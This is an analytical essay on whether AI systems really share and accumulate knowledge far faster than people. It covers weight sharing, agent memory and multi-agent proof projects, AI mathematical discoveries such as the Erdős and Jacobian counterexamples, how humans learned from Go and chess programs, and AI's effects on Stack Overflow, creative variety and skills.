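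A more basic limit is the amount of information in what a copy reads. If one copy reads 10,000 words of English, or about 50,000 characters, the text holds about 50,000 bits by Shannon's estimate. The resulting gradient takes up 16 trillion bits, but it can't give the other copies more information than the text would, because they have the same weights and could calculate the same gradient from the text. Receiving the gradient saves them the work of reading. People don't have this benefit, since nobody can read a book for someone else and hand over the understanding. The amount of work saved depends on how much the copies read between them.

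It is therefore fairer to compare how much language people and models take in. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about four characters. At one bit per character, that is about 60 trillion bits. At the listening rate of 13 bits a second, which uses the same estimate of one bit per character, a person who listens for ten hours a day for 50 years takes in about 8.5 billion bits. The training text is equivalent to about 7,000 such lifetimes of listening.

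That result agrees well with Hinton's estimate that chatbots have learned thousands of times more than any one person, but not with "billions of times", which compares a single exchange between copies with a single human sentence. The calculation is rough, and it counts repetitive web pages as if each contained new information. But "thousands" describes what weight sharing achieves much better than "billions" does. Together, 7,000 people who never read the same thing would take in as much text, though none of them could draw on all of it at once.

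Counting bits also understates how much human conversation conveys, because words can refer to things the listener already knows, as Jiang notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). This is even more true of copies of one model, because the copy that reads a message has exactly the same background knowledge as the copy that wrote it.

### Could brain implants raise the limit?

If the limit is how much each person can take in, a direct connection to the brain might seem like the answer. Elon Musk has described this as the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company. He argues that people can't keep up with AI while they have to communicate through their fingers.

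Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion. They predict that even with the implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. They reason that the eyes and ears are already fast. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and the brain extracts only a tiny part of that for whatever the person is doing. Adding another fast input would not speed up the slower processing that follows. The devices that existed when they wrote had not come near the limit. One system decoded intended speech at 62 words a minute, about half a good typist's rate, which would still greatly help someone who can't speak.

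Jiang is more open to the possibility. Most measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they don't rule out a faster stream of thought that nobody has yet measured. He expects better implants to bring real but diminishing gains, because the user still has to form an intention and confirm that the decoded words are right. He doubts that an implant could install a skill. Copying one pianist's brain activity into another person would work only if it happened to suit that person's hands, muscles and experience. He leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into the brain. There is currently no evidence that implants could bring people close to the speed at which models read.

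### Models in use mostly keep the same weights

Once training is over, the company loads the same weights onto thousands of machines, and the copies start answering questions and doing jobs. Google Research's *The sleep framework* said in October 2026 that language models "remain largely static" from then on. Deployed models have no phase for adding new facts to their long-term knowledge, so the paper proposed one, called "sleep". A model can use what it reads during a conversation, but this doesn't change its weights, so the knowledge is gone when the conversation ends.

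Operators have practical reasons to leave the weights alone. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what accumulates around a released model, including benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes approval from an outside body. All of these refer to one exact set of numbers, and they cease to apply when the numbers change. New training can also damage old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, say that for many organisations these costs are prohibitive, and that a deployed agent is usually as capable on its last day as on its first. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database.)

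One exception is Cursor, the company behind a popular AI coding tool, which trains its Composer model on real interactions with users and produces a new version every five hours. It has used a similar process for the model that suggests code as a programmer types, taking one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. One new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. This is close to what Hinton describes, since one user's interactions can change every copy within hours. The method suits a product whose users quickly accept or reject millions of small suggestions, but it might take years to learn whether a model's advice on legal strategy was right.

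A model may also learn more from updating its weights during use than from keeping notes. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains agents while they work. On the one adversarial task they tested, agents that updated their weights forgot less and did better on later tasks than agents that only kept past experience as text in their context. Companies that freeze their models may therefore be giving up some learning to keep a product they have already tested.

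### What agents pass on in writing

Agents with fixed weights share what they learn much as people do, by writing it down. They keep memory files, save useful procedures and send one another messages.

Tablan and colleagues, whose company sells a memory system for agents, tested how well this works on 97 simulated bank-customer tasks. The agents could already search about 700 policy documents. After each task, an agent wrote a short rule ("when this happens, do that") and saved it in a store that agents could search on later attempts. Agents that were told only whether they had succeeded solved tasks at 1.6 times the original rate. Agents that also saw the correct solution after a failure reached 2.6 times the original rate, and they solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without a memory had failed. These gains came from repeated attempts at the same tasks, so they are stronger evidence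 that the agents retained lessons than that they could apply them to new problems.

The researchers then gave Mistral Large the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, and vice versa, and both models improved. The two models could not have shared these lessons by averaging, because they have different weights and come from different companies. Sharing lessons as text is slower, but it works between any two systems that can read.

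Agents can lose much of what they have learned when they pass it on in writing. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played a game eight times and kept a full record. In the other, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent gained from its history. After eight plays, the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four.

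Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and only a small part from the length of the notes. The games' designers could state all the rules in 300 characters, and a model given their note reached the goal in 95.8 percent of games, against 0.6 percent without it. But a writer who has seen only one game and someone else's guesses cannot detect a rule that becomes visible only over several games. When the writers could consult the full record of earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss. When each new agent received the full record itself, there was no loss.

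Liu based the design on an earlier experiment with people. In 2021 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had chains of eight people play unfamiliar video games and leave messages for the next player. The chains learned about as fast as individuals who could go on playing as long as they liked. The two experiments used different games and rules, so comparing them doesn't prove that people write better notes than AI agents. But Tessler's result suggests that passing on knowledge in sentences can be faster and less painful than Hinton makes it sound. The agents' real advantage was that they could take over the complete record, which in a long-running project few people would have time to read.

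### Teams of identical agents

Agents can also share findings while they work. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents a shared log and tested them on 25 puzzle games that come without instructions. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, because newer ones solve these games easily. Teams of five solved 8.0 percent of the games. Five agents working separately solved 2.2 percent, even when a game counted as solved if any of them finished it. Matching the team would have taken 33 separate agents. On one game, a lone agent failed all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded 65 percent of the time.

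The researchers had told each agent to choose an approach that no other agent had claimed, and to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing clearly better results. These instructions supplied some of the variety that identical copies lack. The benefit also depended on having a score to check. In computing tasks where agents couldn't reliably tell which partial solution was better, two agents that communicated did no better than two that worked alone. On a small computing budget, the effort of coordinating outweighed the benefit.

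Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, because a program called Lean can verify every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days under a researcher's direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents later reproduced the result in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and submitted finished proofs to a common store of files. The second proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

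The researchers gave the 1,000 agents in the second run a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with 47 smaller results from the first project. In the first project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done, and they recovered only when they moved to a platform that recorded which pieces were still unproved. The agents in the second run worked like a very large, very fast group of mathematicians with good shared records, and none of them learned anything by receiving another's weights.

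Other groups of agents cooperate less well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and answer, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived equals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when a single agent served everyone. Evidently, agents with similar or even identical minds can still have problems cooperating when they work for different people.

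It is less clear whether agents can build up knowledge over many generations, as human cultures do. *GlossoGen* (2026) describes agents that invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including agents that couldn't have constructed the languages alone. The researchers conclude that current models have the foundations for cumulative culture. In *TerraLingua* (2026), simulated agents die and leave behind written artifacts that later agents can read and build on. Both studies include conditions that the theory requires, such as accurate copying and records that outlast the agents that wrote them, but neither yet shows anything like the open-ended growth of human culture. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is better evidence that agents can build on earlier work, although people chose which earlier results to give them.

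### Where Hinton's advantage operates

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, and the copy working for a law firm learns that a certain court rejects forms with the date in the wrong place. In Hinton's picture, the other 9,999 copies learn this too, but with most models in use today, they don't. Even the first copy loses the information when the task ends, unless it writes a note. Another copy can benefit only if it has access to the note and looks for it, and the firm may well forbid the company to share anything from its clients' papers. If the company is free to train on the conversation, a later version of the model might learn the rule.

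Weight sharing therefore matters mostly before a model is released. It lets one system read as much as thousands of people, but it makes little difference afterwards except in products like Cursor's. In daily use, copying is a bigger advantage. Training a doctor takes many years, and training a second one takes just as long. A company that has one trained model can start another copy in minutes, and that copy begins with everything the first one learned in training. This doesn't require averaging, and it would work equally well if a single machine had done all the reading very slowly.

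AI agents also have an advantage because they write faster than people and don't need sleep. The second Fermat project produced about two billion tokens of output, compared with six billion in the first. Each of its 1,000 agents wrote an average of about 19 tokens, or roughly 14 words, a second for more than a day. An expert typist writes two words a second.

Nobody has measured how much of AI's total advantage comes from each of these sources. But premise 2 holds for the figures that made Hinton's argument famous. The gap is a factor of billions when measured in bits, but only thousands when measured by the amount read, and agents at work share what they learn through written records that people could also use. The premise fails if it means that the remaining gap is small, because people have no equivalent to copying, or to a single system that has read 7,000 lifetimes' worth of text. The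 weights stay fixed in use largely because of the cost of testing and approving each new version. If that cost falls, companies will have good reason to let their models learn while in use, and much more of what Hinton describes would then happen every day.

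## Whether people can learn what AI systems discover

The first half of premise 3 is that what AI systems learn becomes part of the shared knowledge that people can use. How plausible this sounds depends partly on what one thinks an AI system is.

### Technology or contributor

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with print, markets and government bureaucracies. Much as a market price sums up what buyers and sellers know, a language model produces a selective summary of a huge body of human writing and lets people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on letters by thousands of earlier applicants and on the ratings workers gave the model's answers during training.

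If this is right, premise 3 is almost automatically true, because what people learn from a model is mostly what other people already knew. But it also means AI has little of its own to add. Farrell and colleagues allow that models might reveal patterns no single person could see, and that some future system might discover truths for itself, but they thought existing systems were very far from doing so. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay in the same line of work, still calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

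The opposing view is that an AI system that discovers something new is itself a contributor. The usual example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play its famous Move 37, and the move came from games it had played against itself. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that theories of cultural change, which have traditionally traced new ideas to human creativity, need revising to account for machines.

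Levin Brinkmann and colleagues took a middle position in 2023. They used the term "machine culture" for culture that machines pass on or produce. A recommendation system affects whom people learn from, a chatbot passes on what others have written, and a program like AlphaGo adds something new. One system can do more than one of these, so there is no single answer to whether AI is a technology or a contributor.

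AI's mathematical results in 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that language models only transmit what people already know. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can give many such pairs. Most points in a large grid have 12 others exactly five grid spacings away, since 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a grid. More precisely, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by projecting grids from spaces of more and more dimensions onto the plane.

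Nine mathematicians examined an AI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which the model produced without human help once it had the problem. One of them, Timothy Gowers, writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that another AI system later reached the same central design with its internet access switched off, so it could not have looked the answer up.

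Defenders of the cultural-technology view can point out that most of the ingredients were already in the literature. The nine mathematicians trace the key ideas to three earlier lines of work in number theory. But human inventors also mostly combine what already exists, as the patent records in the section on human groups showed, and nobody concludes that they add nothing. The view still holds for goals, since people chose this problem and gave it to the model.

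### Using, checking and understanding

People can have three levels of access to an AI system's discovery. They can use it, check that it is correct, or understand it well enough to build on it.

AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists can use the shapes without knowing how the system arrived at them. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) point out that AlphaFold's discoveries have so far given people no new intuitions about proteins.

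A result from July 2026 shows how easy checking can be even where understanding is missing. The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the conjecture says, then the formula can be reversed, so two different inputs never give the same output. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude Fable, found a counterexample short enough for a social media post, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces. It turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

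- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), and routine algebra shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program on the day of the announcement. But these checks don't explain why such a formula exists or how to find another. The mathematician Terence Tao began to address that question a day later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a blog post of about 2,400 words on What's new.

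Computers can also check proofs that nobody has read. After the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. This describes well what mathematicians want from a proof, but the theorem is true and can be used whether or not its proof meets that standard.

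### What Go players learned

Understanding is harder to test than use, but professional Go has records good enough to try. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had a superhuman program called KataGo choose its own move in the same position. They then scored the human move as

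quality = 100 − (win chance after KataGo's move − win chance after the human's move)

with both chances in percent. Quality hardly changed for 66 years. It then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

Players also became more inventive. After 2016–17, the first move in each game that created a sequence nobody had played before tended to come earlier. Before the programs appeared, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Ordinary moves then improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so an average gain of 0.6 points a move adds up to roughly 18 percentage points of winning chances against an opponent who has not improved.

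The players had evidently learned something they could apply in unfamiliar positions, rather than only memorising the programs' usual moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99 percent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's line.

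The study compares play before and after a date, so it can't prove that the programs caused all of the change. It also uses KataGo to evaluate play, and KataGo is the kind of program players were learning from. Still, a sudden rise after 66 flat years is hard to explain otherwise.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Go players had to work out the lessons for themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract particular ideas from a network and teach them. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing itself. When it considers a position, it examines many possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers looked for a pattern in its internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line than along a rejected one:

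minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where

- v is a list of numbers that represents the concept;
- z⁺ₜ is the network's internal activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activity at the same step of the rejected line;
- v · z measures how strongly the concept is present;
- ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the numbers in v, and minimising it keeps the concept simple.

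For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality points the other way.

The researchers kept a concept for teaching only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which ruled out 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and 24 of 51 new puzzles on the same concepts afterwards. The biggest individual improvement was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

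In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move from Black, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move created a small weakness that made it possible to sacrifice the queen several moves later for long-term advantage, contrary to ordinary chess principles. Nobody explained the idea to the grandmaster in words, but after seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

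The study tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group, so they may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the later puzzles and then chose another. The researchers suspect that the players fell back on familiar strategies. The experiment is a proof of concept, but its participants were among the people best able to learn from AlphaZero, and even they missed more than half of the puzzles after studying.

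### Whether a discovery outlasts the machine

For a discovery to become part of human culture, people must also pass it on to others who never saw the machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes a 2022 experiment in which people imitated a better but unintuitive AI solution, and later learners failed to adopt it.

Brinkmann and colleagues had more success in their 2026 experiment, which involved 1,155 people. Players made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points with each link they followed. The best strategy, which most people avoid, was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points. Fifteen groups consisted only of people. Another fifteen had three machine players among the eight members of their first generation, and none afterwards. In each of the next four generations, players could see candidates' scores and chose a player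 from the previous generation to learn from.

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only groups discovered the strategy. In nine of the fifteen mixed groups, people used it in every later generation. In the other six, it appeared for a while and then died out. Between 30 and 50 percent of players in the mixed groups could also describe the strategy, so many of them were using it knowingly.

The researchers conclude that a machine's discovery lasts when it is hard for people to find, easy for them to learn, and visibly better. They designed the game to have all three features. The third matters because people need to know whom to copy. In simulations from an earlier version of the study, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), adding machines did not help a hard-to-find strategy survive if learners copied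 a random member of the previous generation. People would also struggle to know whom to copy if a research finding took ten years to show its value.

### How mathematicians reworked an AI proof

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is a well-documented case of people taking an AI discovery through all three levels. An AI model produced the original proof in one go, and people at OpenAI improved the writing with an AI tool. Alon and colleagues then published a simpler and somewhat more general version, whose central section is about four pages long.

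The mathematicians found several things to simplify. The original construction needed special behaviour at many prime numbers, but after reading it Will Sawin saw that one prime was enough. The model had also used a family of number systems based on threes, though twos would have been easier to write down. The mathematicians couldn't tell why, although the model's recorded reasoning includes a line about possible "nuisances" with twos. Their simplified version gives arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is tiny, but any fixed ε above zero refutes the conjecture.

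People started building on the result almost at once. OpenAI announced it on May 20, and an online discussion of how large ε could be began the next day. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites that discussion and a paper by Sawin that gives an explicit value for ε. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, asks whether the proof taught mathematicians anything and answers with a "moderated yes." He says it showed that number theory is more useful for such problems than they had suspected, but introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

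### What decides whether knowledge crosses over

Whether people can learn a discovery depends less on its length than on how much of it experts can fill in for themselves. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the Erdős disproof that takes 14,831 lines of code, while another takes about 33,000. The four-page version is much shorter because its readers can supply the missing steps.

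Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Since an expert could also try every possible hint, he proposes something like

difficulty = 2^k + t

where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time needed to finish the proof with their help. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities to try. For the Erdős problem, he thinks that a few hints would go a long way: look for a counterexample, generalise the grid, and try a sequence of ever larger number systems. Gowers meant this as a measure of how hard a proof is to find, but it also suggests how hard one is to pass on. A discovery that comes down to a few good hints can spread quickly among experts, however much computing it took to find. One that needs thousands of unfamiliar steps can't.

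The hints help only readers with the right background. Gowers himself says he doesn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail.

Good explanations help, but AI systems often write poor ones. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that they dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the interesting ones. He also warns that an explanation can be too smooth. Human authors who struggle with a step usually show it in their writing, through an apology or an unusually careful passage, so readers learn where to slow down. Better models may learn to write this way. Explanations also aren't always necessary, since the Go players and grandmasters learned mainly from examples.

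Study time is harder to increase. Tao expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant, with AI systems producing them faster than people can check, explain and referee them or work them into textbooks. He reports that a website of Erdős's problems already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof. De Toffoli and Duede note that OpenAI released hundreds more solutions at once in October 2026. Nine mathematicians gave the Erdős disproof their attention because it was famous, but most results won't get that much attention.

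AI can do some of this work too, by checking proofs and drafting explanations. But somebody still has to read the explanation.

People can't learn from an AI system's discovery if its owner keeps it private. OpenAI kept its model internal, but it published the disproof and let mathematicians see some of the model's reasoning. Tao says that people can usually learn little about how a proprietary system solved a problem. The chess study depended on access to AlphaZero's internal activity, and outsiders can't examine such activity in a model whose weights are secret.

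Publishing a proof of a famous theorem is good advertising for a company. But if an AI system finds a profitable trading strategy, its owner has reason to keep it secret, because the strategy may stop working once others know it. A manufacturer might also sell a better battery without revealing how it is made. Customers could then use the discovery, but the knowledge would not be shared, so nobody outside the company could check the method or improve on it. Farrell and colleagues see a related danger in the concentrated ownership of large models, whose owners may keep most of the benefits at other people's expense.

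### If people use what they don't understand

People can benefit a great deal from results that none of them understands, as they have from many traditional techniques. But the people who used those techniques had the skill themselves and could teach it. AlphaFold's skill at predicting protein shapes stays in the system, so a biologist who wants another protein's shape has to run AlphaFold again.

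Understanding also helps people see where a result might fail. A proved theorem holds whenever its conditions do, even if no one can follow the proof. But a predicted protein shape may be wrong, and a biologist who can't follow the reasoning behind it has to run an experiment to find out.

The second half of premise 3, that people keep adding to the common stock, is more demanding. Tao argues that many applications of mathematics become possible only after people have fully absorbed the underlying theory. AI systems may not have to wait, because agents can build directly on one another's checked proofs, as they did with Fermat's Last Theorem. AI-only systems could therefore be several steps past a discovery while people are still working out what it means.

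People might still direct such research. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians have always been telescope and astronomer in one, and that AI is changing this. Astronomers can decide where to point a telescope without being one, as long as they understand what they have seen well enough to choose where to look next. If people can use an AI system's answers but can no longer judge which question should follow, human–AI teams will have lost control parity, though they may keep output parity for as long as they have access to the same results.

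## What AI use does to human knowledge sharing

The second half of premise 3 requires people to keep adding to shared knowledge while they use AI. They might add less because they solve problems privately with a chatbot and never publish the answers. Their contributions might also become so similar that each adds little, or they might lose the skills they need to contribute at all.

### Questions that nobody posts

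Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. A programmer who asked there about an error also helped others who later ran into it, because the answer stayed online. Someone who asks a chatbot usually gets an answer faster, but nobody else sees it.

Posting on Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate ChatGPT's effect. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with four sites ChatGPT was less able to replace. Two were programming sites for Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two were forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen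 by 25 percent relative to these sites. The true effect was probably larger, because ChatGPT must have drawn some people away from the comparison sites too.

Since then, new questions on Stack Overflow have almost stopped. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) counts 109,120 in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026, a fall of more than 99 percent. Nobody has separated AI's share of this longer decline from other causes. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points to a moderators' strike in 2023 and to changes in the site's rules on AI content. Many newcomers also found the site unfriendly, but they had complained about this long before the collapse. The pattern of losses suggests that AI is the main cause. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the first questions to disappear were easy ones on well-covered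 topics, which chatbots answer best.

Stack Overflow's head of community replies that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge" (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). This is a good answer for most of the questions people no longer post. If a model can answer a question from its training data, the answer is probably already part of shared human knowledge, and another explanation of how to sort a list adds nothing.

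It is less convincing for hard questions. Han and colleagues found that advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent of all questions about the programming language Python in three years. But the total shrank so much that the number of advanced questions must have fallen too. If the same shares applied to the whole site, it received about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,000 in December 2025.

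The site may also be losing the people who would answer its questions. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. A study of seven related communities found that newcomers were leaving while regulars stayed. Where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half, according to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026). Many experts on these sites began by asking something basic, so basic questions may have helped recruit experts even when they added little knowledge themselves.

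Programmers also share knowledge by publishing code. In *Coding Alone?*, Tianhe Jiang (2026) followed about 38,000 freelance developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, from 2019 to 2025. Before mid-2022, developers reviewed and discussed other people's work more in months when they produced more themselves. This link then weakened by about 44 percent, and by more among heavy users of AI. It could have weakened because developers produced more code with the same amount of discussion, so the finding doesn't show that they publish less. According to the title of GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update*, open-source collaboration is accelerating worldwide. Open code lets others reuse a solution, though it often leaves out why the programmer chose it and what failed first.

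When people talk privately with a chatbot, the AI company keeps the record. It can train its next model on these conversations, as Cursor does with its users' reactions, but its competitors can't. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this turns a public resource into a private database and gives the first successful company a growing advantage.

### Better stories that are more alike

Variety matters because a group can combine or choose between ideas only if they differ. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which 293 people each wrote a story of about eight sentences. Some worked alone, some could ask a language model for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Other people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored about 8 percent higher for novelty than those written alone, and 9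 percent higher for usefulness, a measure that included whether a publisher could develop the story. Less creative writers gained most. But stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another than stories written alone.

Each writer had a good reason to accept help because it improved their story. The downside appeared only across the whole collection, so no single writer would notice it.

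Studies of other kinds of writing have found similar results. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, which found that essays written with ChatGPT were much more alike than essays written without it. Also in 2025, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues gave Indian and American writers automatic suggestions, and the Indians' writing moved towards American styles. This similarity is more worrying because it removes some of the differences in background that human groups have and copies of a model lack.

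Other experiments have found no loss of variety, or even a gain. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write essays with two versions of a language model. Essays became more alike with the version that developers had trained further to follow instructions and please users, but not with the version that had only learned to predict text. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people ideas from earlier participants and from ChatGPT, then asked them for new uses for everyday objects. When most of the examples came from AI, the group's ideas became more varied, but individual ideas were no more creative.

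These results are consistent if ideas become more alike because many people start with the same few suggestions. Doshi and Hauser's writers all asked one model for ideas on a small set of topics, while Ashkinaze's participants saw examples that changed as the experiment went on. Whether AI makes a society's ideas more alike will therefore depend on how many different models people use and whether those models give everyone the same suggestions.

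### Losing skills, or never learning them

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

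The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave several reasons for caution, including a possible increase in workload. The study includes 795 examinations from before the tool arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may miss more. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, hardly changed.

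A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through a period without AI, a period with it and another without it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres wide:

| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
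| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once AI is removed. But their study was a weak test for the inexperienced doctors, three of whom did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period. Together, the two studies make a temporary loss of attention plausible and give little reason to think experienced doctors permanently forget how to find adenomas.

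AI use may do more harm to people who have not yet learned a skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed as a tutor, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent. But on a later exam without AI, students who had used this chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised with no AI. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127 percent and did not significantly lower exam scores. It gave hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes.

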